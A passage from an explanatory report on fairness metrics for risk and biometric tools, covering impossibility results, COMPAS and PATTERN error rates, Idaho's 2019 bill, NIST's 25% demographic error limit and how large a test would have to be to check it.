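A regulator could limit the gap in true positive rates here and also require predictive parity, since both gaps are zero. If it added a 5-point limit on the gap in false positive rates, the tool would fail, and the developer could comply only by giving up equal precision or equal true positive rates. Suppose the developer raises group B's false positive rate to 0.26 and keeps both true positive rates at 0.6. Precision in group B then falls to 0.5, so the label is right half the time in group B, compared with 70% of the time in group A. If the developer instead keeps precision equal and lowers group A's false positive rate to 0.11, the tool catches only 26% of group A's reoffenders, compared with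 60% of group B's. A rule that starts by limiting false positives has the same problem, because a tool with equal precision across groups can usually equalize one error rate but not both.

It also matters whether the limit applies to the difference between the groups' false positive rates or to their ratio. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, group A's false positive rate is 2.3 times group B's unless the tool is perfect. The difference can still be small if the tool flags few people. At a precision of 0.7, a tool that flags only a fifth of reoffenders in each group has false positive rates of about 0.09 and 0.04. It meets a 5-point limit but fails any ratio limit below 2.3.

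The same calculation shows that if COMPAS had been equally precise for both races and had flagged the same share of reoffenders in each, the difference in base rates would still have made the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the White one. The actual ratio in Broward was 1.9. Most of the remaining difference arose because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of White ones.

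### The Kleinberg theorem and its exceptions

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores that are probabilities, with no cutoff. Their theorem concerns three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** among people with a score of 0.3, 30% reoffend in every group, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** reoffenders have the same average score in every group.
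- **Balance for the negative class:** non-reoffenders have the same average score in every group.

The three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, where x is the average score for non-reoffenders and y is the average for reoffenders, both the same across groups. This rearranges to p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x. If one group's base rate is 0.5, 1 − y must equal x. If the other's is 0.3, 1 − y must equal about 2.3 times x. Both can be true only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means perfect prediction.

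### Whether tolerances soften the conflict

The theorem concerns exact equality, and a rule with a tolerance does not ask for that. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that small tolerances remove much of the conflict. They first consider false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy, and allow each to differ between groups by up to γ. If the base rates differ by ε, a tool can meet all three limits at this share of the possible combinations of error rates:

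4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε²

For base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and a tolerance of 5 points, the share is 75%. The result is less impressive than it looks because the third condition, overall accuracy, is easy to meet. All the limits can hold whenever a group's false positive and false negative rates differ by at most 2γ/ε, which is 50 points here.

Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for the case where precision replaces accuracy, so they counted workable combinations on a grid. The number rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points.

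Groups A and B are right at that limit, and a 5-point tolerance is not enough to meet the rule at their current accuracy. If group B stays the same and group A's precision rises to 0.75 while its true positive rate falls to 0.55, group A's false positive rate drops from 0.26 to 0.18, which is still 7 points above group B's. With 10-point tolerances, group A can have a precision of 0.80 and a true positive rate of 0.50, and the false positive gap shrinks to 1.5 points. The rule can then be met, but it allows a tool to miss half the reoffenders in group A and 40% in group B.

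Bell and colleagues also tested five real datasets. For predicting employment in New York, where the rates are 44% among women and 49% among men, all three gaps could be kept within limits however many people the tool selected. This was never possible for a German exam in Ukraine, where the outcome rate was 27% among rural students and 9% among urban ones, or for a Ukrainian-language exam with rates of 4% among women and 11% among men. When outcomes are rare, a small difference in percentage points can still be a large ratio. The researchers' program used the true outcomes to choose whom to select, so the successful cases show only that a fair set of selections exists. A real model has to predict the outcomes and may not be able to find such a set.

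*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a lower limit on the tolerances a regulator can demand:

gap in base rates × average error of the score ≤ calibration gap + weighted average of the two score gaps

The average error is the average distance between people's scores and their outcomes (1 for reoffending, 0 for not). One score gap is the difference between the groups' average scores among reoffenders, and the other is the same difference among non-reoffenders. If the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, the average error is 0.4 and there is no calibration gap, the two score gaps must average at least 8 points (0.08), so no such score could meet a cap of 5 points on both. Halving the error would lower the minimum to 4 points, so better prediction makes a tight cap easier to meet.

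Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) identified conditions under which calibrated scores can be used to make decisions with equal error rates. A judge then has a score that means the same thing for everyone, although the decisions will generally lack predictive parity. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that people behave the same way whatever rule is used to classify them. If they respond to the rule, a well-chosen one can achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity, even when obeying the law is harder for one group than for another. To choose such a rule, a regulator would need to know how people respond, which is hard to measure in criminal justice.

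### Differences in the distribution of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel raise a deeper objection to error-rate rules in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). A group's error rates depend on how risk is spread among its members as well as on how the system treats them, so groups can have different rates even when the system treats equally risky people alike. Suppose a perfectly calibrated tool flags everyone with more than a 50% risk of reoffending in two groups of 100 people.

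| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk, all labeled | 50 | 20 |
| Everyone else, none labeled | 50 with a 20% risk | 80 with a 35% risk |
| Base rate | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| True positive rate | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| False positive rate | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The gaps arise because more of group C's members are above the cutoff. Chouldechova's result does not explain them, since the base rates are equal. To close the gaps, the tool would have to release some people in group C who are as risky as those it labels in group D, or label people in group D whose risk is only 35%.

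Error rates can also improve for bad reasons. If the police arrested another 100 members of group C who each had a 20% risk, the group would gain 80 non-reoffenders with low scores. Its false positive rate would fall from 0.33 to 0.14, close to group D's, even though the tool would treat the original 100 people the same.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, used the Broward data to estimate the effects of requiring equal rates across groups in a hypothetical county that detains 30% of defendants. The rule that prevents the most violent crime uses one risk cutoff for everyone. Compared with that rule, requiring equal false positive rates for Black and White defendants raised violent reoffending among those released by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people in jail were low-risk defendants who would otherwise have gone free.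 Requiring equal detention rates, a form of selection-rate parity, raised these estimates to 9% and 17%. The number of people in jail is the same under each rule, so the effects come from changing who is detained.

### Replies to the objection

One answer is that the distribution of risk depends partly on the tool. The 80 people in group D with a 35% risk may include some who are almost certain to reoffend and many who are almost certain not to, and better data might tell them apart. Cole, and later Hardt and colleagues, favored error-rate rules partly because such rules give institutions a reason to look for that data. The objection is strongest when the scores already use all the useful information about both groups, but a regulator will rarely know whether they do.

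The law professor Deborah Hellman defends error-rate comparisons on different grounds in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. Acting on a score means accepting some false positives and some false negatives, and Hellman compares the ratio of the two in each group. In Broward County, COMPAS wrongly labeled about 1.5 Black defendants as likely to reoffend for every Black reoffender it missed, compared with about 0.8 for White defendants. Hellman considers a difference between groups in this ratio a reason to suspect unfairness, though not proof of it.

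This limit on the claim is sensible because the distribution of risk also affects the ratio. With the same cutoff, group C has 20 false positives and 10 false negatives, while group D has 8 false positives and 28 false negatives. Hellman's argument is therefore a better reason to require an investigation of a gap than to penalize it automatically.

Error rates also matter because a label can change how people are treated. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives everyone with a higher-risk label a longer penalty. The average difference in penalty between Black and White people who do not reoffend is then the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label added 30 days in jail, the Broward gap of 21 points would mean that Black non-reoffenders spent about six more days in jail, on average, than White non-reoffenders. That harm is real even if risk distributions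 explain the whole gap. Where a label leads to help, such as a place on a treatment program, a false positive may do no harm, and the people the tool misses go without that help.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute relied on police and court records to decide who had reoffended. If the police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, those records distort the comparison. (Defendants held in jail are a further problem, since nobody can observe what they would have done if released.)

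Suppose two groups of 1,000 people behave identically. In each group, 500 people reoffend, and a tool labels 300 of the reoffenders and 100 of the others as high risk. The police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in the heavily policed group and 50% of those in the lightly policed group, regardless of how the tool labeled them.

| | True rates, both groups | Heavily policed group, by arrests | Lightly policed group, by arrests |
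|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as reoffenders | 500 | 400 | 250 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| True positive rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The tool treats the groups identically, yet the arrest data make it look too harsh on the lightly policed group. If a developer adjusted it to achieve predictive parity by arrests, it would label more people in the heavily policed group or fewer in the other, which would build the difference in policing into the scores. A tool that already has parity by arrests, as COMPAS roughly had, may therefore be harsher on a heavily policed group than the arrest data suggest.

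The true positive rate stays the same in this example because the police catch labeled and unlabeled reoffenders equally often. That may not be true in practice, because a person who lives where the police make many arrests is more likely both to have the long record that raises a risk score and to be caught again.

### Idaho's 2019 bill

Idaho came close to writing equal error rates into law. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would have barred the state and its local governments from using a pretrial risk tool until someone had shown it to be "free of bias" against every class that discrimination law protects. The tool would have had to "predict successfully at the same rate" for people inside and outside each class, with a "balanced" rate of error between them.

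The bill set no tolerance, and its two requirements may contradict each other. If "predicting successfully" means precision, and balance means equal false positive and false negative rates, then by Chouldechova's identity no imperfect tool can meet both requirements when base rates differ. If "predicting successfully" instead means overall accuracy, a tool could comply, but only if its false positive rate equaled its false negative rate, since otherwise accuracy would differ along with base rates. Even then, exact equality for every protected class would be almost impossible to find in real data.

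According to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, opponents in the legislature had the more practical concern that a strict bias test would block efforts to release people who were in jail only because they could not afford bail. The sponsor, Representative Greg Chaney, said he would rather do without the tools than use biased ones. The ACLU of Idaho supported the bill, and its policy director testified that the tools "cannot avoid racial bias", as KTVB reported.

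Chaney nonetheless moved the House amendment that deleted the bias test. The version that passed, *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate*, requires the records behind a tool to be open for public inspection and testing. It lets defendants see the data and calculations behind their scores and stops developers from withholding the records as trade secrets. The Senate approved it 33 to 0 and the House 60 to 0, according to LegiScan's *ID H0118* (2019). EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) called it the first state law of its kind. A defense lawyer in Idaho can now ask for the records and calculate the error rates, but the law sets no limit on the gap between groups.

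### PATTERN in federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to use a risk tool for federal prisoners, review it every year and reduce any disparities "to the greatest extent possible", but sets no maximum gap. The resulting tool, PATTERN, sorts prisoners into minimum, low, medium and high risk. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit toward early release or transfer for every 30 days in programs, and those who stay at minimum or low risk earn another five days. People at medium or high risk must petition the warden before they can use their credits, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office.

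The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covered 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. They left before the tool, PATTERN, came into use, so the reviewers calculated their scores afterwards and the scores could not have influenced what happened to them. The results below are for men, with medium or high risk counted as a prediction of any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years.

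| Men | Base rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Black | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Native American | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Asian | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.67 |

Black men who did not reoffend were more than twice as likely as their White counterparts to be in the higher-risk categories. The National Institute of Justice points out that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness when base rates differ between groups. It also cites Goel and colleagues' view that false positive gaps often "tell us more about the underlying populations than about bias in the algorithm".

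Those arguments explain only part of this gap. If precision and true positive rates had been equal across the two groups, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate for Black men about 1.3 times the rate for White men, but it was about 2.2 times. The tool's positive predictions were also less often right for Black men, so it fell short on predictive parity too, again to their disadvantage. Northpointe could respond to ProPublica's findings on error rates by pointing to roughly equal precision, but the Justice Department can't do that here.

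The reviewers gave most weight to another test, which compares how often people of different races with the same score reoffend. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than White men with the same score, so PATTERN overestimated their risk relative to White men's, and by more than in earlier reviews. It did the same for Hispanic men, by 4.3 points, and for Asian men, by 9.3. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the true overestimate for Black men is larger than measured. On the separate score for violent crime, however, Black men were 4.9 points more likely to be arrested than White men with the same score.

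For Native American men, the two kinds of test give conflicting results. Their false positive rate is as high as Black men's, which suggests that the tool is too harsh on them. Yet they were 12.5 points more likely to reoffend than White men with the same score, and 53% of those PATTERN placed in the lower-risk categories reoffended. A limit on the false positive gap would push the developer to lower their risk labels, while a rule requiring the same score to mean the same likelihood of reoffending in every group would push it to raise them.

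The women's results show how a limit on error-rate gaps can miss a problem. False positive rates were 0.11 for White women, 0.13 for Black women and 0.09 for Hispanic women, all within 5 points of each other. But Black women were 7.9 points less likely to reoffend than White women with the same score. The tool places so few women in the higher-risk categories that overestimating Black women's risk by this much barely affects their false positive rate.

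The Justice Department adopted a corrected version of PATTERN in 2022 after reviewers found scoring errors. It said the new version would "neither exacerbate nor solve these racial bias issues" (Connecticut Public, 2022). The department also moved the cutoffs between risk categories, which reduced the racial impact but did not make equal scores mean the same thing across racial groups. The Bureau of Prisons is working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure that counts new convictions instead of arrests, but the 2024 review gave no date for it. According to GAO, the 2022 version was still the latest in January 2026, and the department's duty to report annually to Congress on the First Step Act had expired in 2025.

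## The 25 percent limit in US digital identity rules

The First Step Act told the Justice Department to reduce disparities in PATTERN but didn't set a maximum gap. US government rules for checking identity online do set a maximum gap in error rates. The rules come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for federal agencies. The SP 800-63A-4 volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) covers identity proofing, which means confirming that someone who opens an online account is who they claim to be.

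In a typical remote check, an applicant photographs a driver's license and takes a selfie. Software scores how similar the two faces are, and the applicant passes if the score reaches a cutoff. Under requirement 12 of the guidelines' section on biometrics, such technology may perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the overall population.

### What the 25% applies to

The phrase "25% worse" is ambiguous, but NIST's two examples both apply it to error rates. If the overall false non-match rate is 0.006, no group's rate may exceed 0.0075. If the overall false match rate is 0.0001, no group's may exceed 0.000125. If the limit applied to true positive rates instead, a system that recognised 99.4% of genuine applicants overall could recognise only about 75% of those in one group.

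The first example is an equal opportunity limit. The positive decision is a confirmed identity, and the people who deserve it are those who own the documents they present. A false non-match is a false negative, so a group at the limit would have a true positive rate of 0.9925, compared with 0.994 overall. This means 1.5 more refusals per 1,000 genuine attempts.

The second example limits false positives, so the two together amount to equalized odds with a tolerance. A false match benefits the impostor and harms the person being impersonated. If software confuses older women with one another more often than it confuses young men with one another, older women are easier to impersonate. The rule does not also require predictive parity, so it avoids the conflict Chouldechova identified.

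A system must also have a false non-match rate of at most 1 in 100 and a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 across the population as a whole.

Providers must use a single fixed cutoff because NIST considers it infeasible to change the cutoff for each group. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a system usually cannot reconfigure itself according to who is in the photo. Providers therefore cannot set a separate cutoff for each group, which was the remedy Hardt and colleagues gave their hypothetical lender. Nor can they always fix a gap by moving the single cutoff. If the software gives one group higher similarity scores in all comparisons, that group will have more false matches and fewer false non-matches than the others. A stricter cutoff reduces false matches for everyone but causes more false non-matches, and it may barely change the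 ratio between groups.

The provider must compare groups by sex, age and skin tone "when these factors affect biometric performance". That condition is slightly circular, because a provider can find out whether a factor matters only by testing it. The requirement doesn't specify how many age bands or skin tones to use, or whether to test combinations such as older women with dark skin. Broad categories make the limit easier to meet. If a system works badly for people over 75 but well for those between 50 and 75, it may still comply when they are tested as a single "over 50" group.

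Independent bodies, such as accredited laboratories, must periodically test the software, including how it performs across groups. The provider must also assess it in conditions close to actual use, and publish the results. A summary is enough if it shows performance against the required limits and for each tested group.

The 25% limit does not cover other steps at which genuine applicants can fail. NIST allows software that checks whether a license is authentic to reject up to 10% of genuine documents, ten times the allowance for faces, and sets no limit on the gap between groups at that step. Applicants' details must also match official or commercial records. ID.me, a large identity-checking company, told NIST that these record checks work less consistently across demographic groups than face comparison does. The company has an interest in promoting biometrics, but its claim is plausible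 because people with no credit history or a recent change of address are harder to find in such records.

### The rule for logging in

NIST's companion volume on authentication, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025, SP 800-63B-4), covers people who use a face or fingerprint to log in to an existing account. It requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better in every group. The groups to consider are based on sex and skin tone, with no mention of age. For false non-matches, it only recommends an overall rate below 5%, so there is no equal opportunity limit at login.

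Two invented systems show how the false match rules differ.

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Overall false match rate | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |
| Worst group's false match rate | 0.000125 | 0.00008 |
| Worst group ÷ overall | 1.25 | 4 |
| 25% limit (identity proofing) | meets | fails |
| Group minimum (login) | fails | meets |

Even the worst-served group is safer under System Q than the worst-served group under System P. System Q fails the 25% limit only because its other groups are safer still. For false matches, where the main concern is that an impostor gets in, the group minimum seems the better rule. It guarantees everyone the same basic level of protection and doesn't penalize a provider for exceeding that level for some groups.

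NIST tolerates more false non-matches at login than during identity proofing because a user logging in can often try again or use another method. Providers must offer an alternative that does not use biometrics. A false non-match during identity proofing can do more harm because it may delay an applicant's access to a government benefit.

### Comparing each group with everyone

The 25% limit applies to the difference between a group's error rate and the rate for the overall population, which includes that group. Two groups' rates can therefore differ by much more than 25%. Suppose half the applicants belong to a group with a false non-match rate of 0.0075 and half to a group with a rate of 0.0045. The overall rate is 0.006, so both rates are within the limit, but people in the first group are 1.67 times as likely to be wrongly refused as people in the second.

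The permitted ratio also depends on the groups' sizes. Let w be the worse-served group's share of the population. For two groups, the largest ratio between their error rates that the limit allows is

1.25 × (1 − w)/(1 − 1.25 × w)

| Worse-served group's share of applicants | Largest permitted ratio between the two groups |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.29 |
| 25% | 1.36 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 70% | 3.00 |
| 80% or more | no limit |

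The larger a group is, the closer the overall error rate is to its own. A group that makes up at least 80% of applicants cannot have an error rate more than 25% above the overall rate, even if the other group has no errors. The limit is therefore strictest when a small minority has the higher error rate, which is probably the case that worries most people. It is much weaker for comparing men and women, who each make up about half of the population.

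A provider can also breach the limit by improving its system. In the example with rates of 0.0075 and 0.0045, suppose better software cuts the lower rate to 0.003. The overall rate falls to 0.00525 and the cap to about 0.0066, so the first group is now over the limit even though its rate is still 0.0075. The provider therefore has a reason to delay the improvement until it can help both groups, although the delay would not benefit the first group.

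One practical advantage of comparing each group with the overall population is that the overall rate is based on more data than any single group's, so chance affects it less. If each group were instead compared with the best-served one, a small group that happened to do unusually well in a test could make all the others fail.

### How large a test would have to be

Suppose a group's true false non-match rate is 0.006, the same as the overall rate. To show that it is below the cap of 0.0075, a provider needs enough genuine attempts to separate two small numbers. If it wants 95% confidence in the result, and an 80% chance that a group this good will pass, the number of attempts is

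[(1.645 × √(0.0075 × 0.9925) + 0.84 × √(0.006 × 0.994))/(0.0075 − 0.006)]² ≈ 19,000

The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call the test's power. With a sample this size, the provider would expect about 114 failures and could have about 123 and still pass. The calculation treats the overall rate as known exactly, so a real test would need somewhat more attempts.

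Each group needs its own 19,000 attempts. The same person can count toward a sex, an age band and a skin tone, but three age bands would still require at least 57,000 attempts. Repeated attempts by one person help less than attempts by different people, because if the software fails to recognise someone once, it is more likely to fail with that person again.

Better software makes the test harder, because the cap shrinks along with the error rate.

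| Error | Overall rate | Cap for each group | Comparisons needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| False non-match | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 11,400 |
| False non-match | 0.006 | 0.0075 | 19,000 |
| False non-match | 0.001 | 0.00125 | 115,000 |
| False match | 0.0001 | 0.000125 | 1,150,000 |

Testing the false match cap takes more than a million comparisons between different people. About 1,500 people can be paired with one another in more than a million ways, but those pairs are not independent. Each person appears in about 1,500 of them, so one person whose face the software easily confuses with others could produce many of the errors. If each person appeared in only one pair, the test would need 2.3 million people from every group.

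A provider could instead compare the measured rates with the cap directly and ignore uncertainty. Requirement 12 does not specify a confidence level, so many providers may do this. With 1,000 genuine attempts, a group whose true rate equals the overall rate of 0.006 would then have about a 26% chance of failing. A group with a true rate of 0.009, 50% worse than overall, would have about a 32% chance of passing. A test of that size is very weak evidence for or against compliance, so much depends on whether the provider must prove compliance or the regulator must prove a violation.

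Commercial certification uses far smaller tests. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, certifies face verification products that meet its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). Accredited laboratories test each product's false accept rate, which is similar to the false match rate but covers a whole transaction, which may include several attempts. At the lower of two levels, a laboratory needs only 25 test subjects and confirms a rate below 1 in 100, while the vendor supplies its own data to support a rate of 1 in 10,000. At the higher level, the laboratory uses 100 subjects and confirms a rate below 1 in 3,000. Neither test is large enough to verify NIST's overall limit of 1 in 10,000, let alone a 25% excess over it.

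The FIDO Alliance also offers vendors an optional test across demographic groups, which requires 245 subjects. The test sets a group minimum, requiring a false reject rate below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups. The alliance chose a fixed benchmark because each group might have only about 50 people, and it used simulations to keep the risk of failing a group by chance below 5%.

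That choice protects vendors from false alarms, but it makes the test insensitive. If 50 people each make one attempt and all succeed, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 5.8%, nearly eight times the 0.75% in NIST's example. The FIDO test can catch a product that works very badly for one group, but it cannot show that a product meets the 25% limit.

### Other ways to measure the gap

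NIST requires providers to follow an international standard for testing biometrics across groups, ISO/IEC 19795-10, which ISO/IEC (2024) published in October of that year and had marked for revision by early 2025. The standard deals with how to measure and report gaps, and leaves the size of a tolerable gap to others. The simplest measures are the difference between two groups' error rates and their ratio. With many groups, a tester needs a way to summarize all the rates in one number, and NIST describes two that the standard makes mandatory:

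- The worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. To find the geometric mean of n rates, multiply them together and take the nth root. A result of 1 means that all the groups are equal.
- The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is based on the average difference between pairs of groups, relative to the mean rate. It runs from 0, when all the groups are equal, to 1.

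Neither is the same as NIST's 25% test, and they can rank systems differently. Suppose two systems each serve four groups of equal size.

| | System R | System S |
|---|---|---|
| False non-match rates (%) | 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.72, 0.72, 0.72, 0.24 |
| Overall rate (%) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Worst group ÷ overall | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| Worst minus best (percentage points) | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Worst ÷ best | 1.67 | 3.00 |
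| Worst ÷ geometric mean | 1.27 | 1.32 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.14 | 0.20 |

System S is slightly fairer by the 25% test but less fair by every other measure, because it serves one group three times as well as the rest. It is acceptable if the rule is meant to ensure that nobody does much worse than average, but not if the rule is meant to stop any group from having a large advantage.

The geometric mean is useful for false match rates because they can vary by factors of 100. Suppose one group has a rate of 1 in 1,000 and another of the same size has a rate of 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is almost entirely due to the first group, so that group's rate is only about twice the average. With two groups of equal size, the higher rate can never be more than twice the ordinary average, however large the gap. The geometric mean is 1 in 10,000, and the first group's rate is 10 times that.

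### Whether face recognition software can comply

NIST continually evaluates face recognition algorithms that developers submit. Its *FRTE Demographics* summarizes how each algorithm's error rates vary between groups. For false matches, it compares 50 groups defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, and it reports both ISO summary measures. The results indicate how far a product is from the 25% limit. They cannot establish that it complies, because region of birth is only a rough guide to skin tone and the photos are of better quality than many selfies.

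The limit looks achievable for false non-matches. In July 2022, an algorithm from the company Corsight had a worst rate only 1.01 times the geometric mean, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. NIST's comparison of false non-matches covers only regions of birth, so an algorithm could score this well and still have a gap by age or sex. Gaps in false non-matches often come from poor photographs. Bad lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height may capture very tall or short people at an angle. A provider can reduce such gaps by improving the instructions or the camera software, without changing the algorithm.

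For false matches, however, the same Corsight algorithm's worst rate was 20.63 times the geometric mean. NIST's 25% limit uses the overall rate as its comparator instead, so this isn't a direct test of compliance, but an algorithm with that much variation could comply only if some groups' rates were extremely low.

NIST gives a more detailed example using an algorithm from another developer, Innovatrics. With one cutoff for everyone, its false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The last rate is more than 200 times the first. Even among men aged 20 to 35, rates ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550 depending on where they were born.

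These gaps appear in high-quality portraits, so better photography will not remove them. NIST attributes them to developers who have not trained their algorithms on sufficiently diverse faces or trained them to equalize false match rates. It also shows that the gaps vary considerably between algorithms. In one-to-many searches, which compare a face with a whole database, one algorithm's results implied a false match rate about 60 times as high for West African women as for Eastern European women. For another algorithm, the rate was about 4 times as high, which would still put it 60% above the average if the two groups were of equal size.

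So some algorithms could probably meet the cap on false non-matches, at least across regions of birth, but none of these examples comes close for false matches. To comply, a buyer would have to choose carefully among algorithms and then test the chosen one by skin tone.

The false match cap also depends on which pairs of people a tester counts. The cutoff in the Innovatrics example was meant to give an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000, yet even young Polish men had about twice that rate. This can happen if the overall figure includes pairs who differ in sex, age or origin, whom software can easily tell apart.

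Requirement 12 does not make clear which pairs of people count toward the overall false match rate, and that choice can matter more than the 25% limit. Suppose that men and women each make up half of the applicants. Two women falsely match once in 10,000 comparisons, as do two men, and a man never matches a woman. If the tester pairs people at random, half the pairs are mixed and the overall rate is 1 in 20,000. Both sexes then have twice the overall rate and fail the 25% limit, although their false match rates are equal. If the tester pairs only people of the same sex, both pass easily.

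### Where the figure came from

NIST set the 25 percent limit after several years and two public drafts. The first draft had drawn 3,400 pieces of feedback by the time comments closed in April 2023, according to Biometric Update's *More nuanced biometrics test guidance and new vouching roles tipped for NIST*. The second draft, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024), still had no numerical limit. It required "similar performance characteristics" across groups defined by "age, race, sex, etc."

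An auditor could not measure compliance with that wording. One identity company asked in its comments whether the rate for the worst-served group could be 100 times that of the best-served group, or only 10 times. It noted that the biometrics community had no agreed tolerance and suggested NIST consider adding one. Comments closed in October 2024, and a NIST timeline put completion of the text in March 2025. NIST therefore added the 25% limit between the second draft and publication in July 2025, without releasing a further public draft for comment.

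NIST gives no reason in Requirement 12 for choosing 25%. The figure happens to match the four-fifths rule, since a group's error rate is 25% above the overall rate exactly when the overall rate is four-fifths of the group's. NIST does not draw that connection, and the four-fifths rule applies to selection rates, not error rates.

The final version added a numerical limit but removed some of the draft's other protections. Under the draft, a provider that discovered significant differences between groups had to act quickly to close them and offer redress to the people affected. Requirement 12 drops that duty, although the guidelines still require a general complaints process. The draft also required independent retesting of a provider's algorithm after every update, while the final text requires only periodic independent tests and recommends that providers run internal tests as updates arrive.

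The final version also changed the rule for one-to-many searches, which providers use to check whether an applicant has already enrolled under another name. The draft limited wrong matches to 1 in 1,000 searches for each demographic group, but the final version applies that limit only overall. The 25% rule probably doesn't cover these searches either, because it applies to "verification", which normally means comparing one person with one claimed identity. This is a significant omission because small differences in false match rates grow with the size of the database.

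NIST illustrates the problem with an invented database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. A search for a woman who isn't in the database then has about a 20% chance of returning a false match, compared with 0.8% for a man. The guidelines require a person to review the match before the provider can turn her away.

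### Certification and a federal field test

The Kantara Initiative, a nonprofit organization, certifies identity services against the NIST guidelines. It has published assessment criteria for the new identity proofing volume and then, in 2026, for the login volume (Biometric Update, *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*). Assessors in such programs check a provider's documents and test reports against the criteria, and do not normally recruit thousands of people to measure error rates. A certificate therefore can't be more reliable on the 25% limit than the laboratory test behind it. If the test report shows an error rate of 0.007 for a group, against a cap of 0.0075, the assessor needs to know how many people in that group were tested to judge whether its true rate is likely to be under the cap.

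ID.me asked NIST to accept results from NIST's own face recognition evaluation as the independent test. Using those results would give assessors much larger samples and a common basis for comparing products. The evaluation would not be enough by itself, because it groups people by region of birth and uses photos from border crossings and visa-style applications, while the guidelines require an assessment in conditions close to those of actual use. BIO-iTC, an industry group, wanted NIST to accept tests under industry programs such as FIDO's as well. The final guidelines require conformity with the ISO/IEC standards, which the FIDO program also draws on.

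Before the 25% limit existed, the General Services Administration, which provides shared services to other federal agencies, sponsored a field study of remote identity proofing. Kaniz Fatima and colleagues reported the results in *A Large-Scale Study of Performance and Equity of Commercial Remote Identity Verification Technologies Across Demographics* (2024). They tested five commercial services on 3,991 people and looked for statistically distinguishable differences by age, gender, race or ethnicity, and skin tone. Two services showed none. One of the others wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often, and another worked better for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants than for everyone else.

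One of the two services that passed had a false negative rate of 10.5%, with a margin of 4.5 points either way, and every group's rate fell within that margin. The rate covers more than the face comparison, so NIST's 1% limit does not apply to it directly. But even with nearly 4,000 people in the study, the margin was wider than a 25% tolerance would be. A 25% tolerance on 10.5% would allow a group's rate to reach about 13.1%, while a group with a rate of 15% would still have counted as equitable in the study.

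## Police face recognition and limits without a number

NIST's 25% limit covers people who want software to recognise them, but police use similar software to find people who have not asked for this. An error can make an innocent person a suspect. Legislators have worried that such errors fall unequally on different groups, but they have mostly demanded small differences in error rates without saying how small.

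In a typical police search, an officer submits a photo of an unknown person, and the software compares it with a database, often of custody photos, and returns the faces whose similarity scores exceed a cutoff. The true positive rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return anyone. Both rates are per search, whereas the false match rate in NIST's identity rules is per pair of faces.

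### Virginia's 98 percent

In 2022 Virginia lifted its year-old ban on face recognition by most police agencies, as WTVR's *Virginia lifts ban on police facial recognition technology* (2022) reported. The House first defeated the bill to lift the ban 46 to 53, then reconsidered and passed it, according to LegiScan's *VA SB741* (2022).

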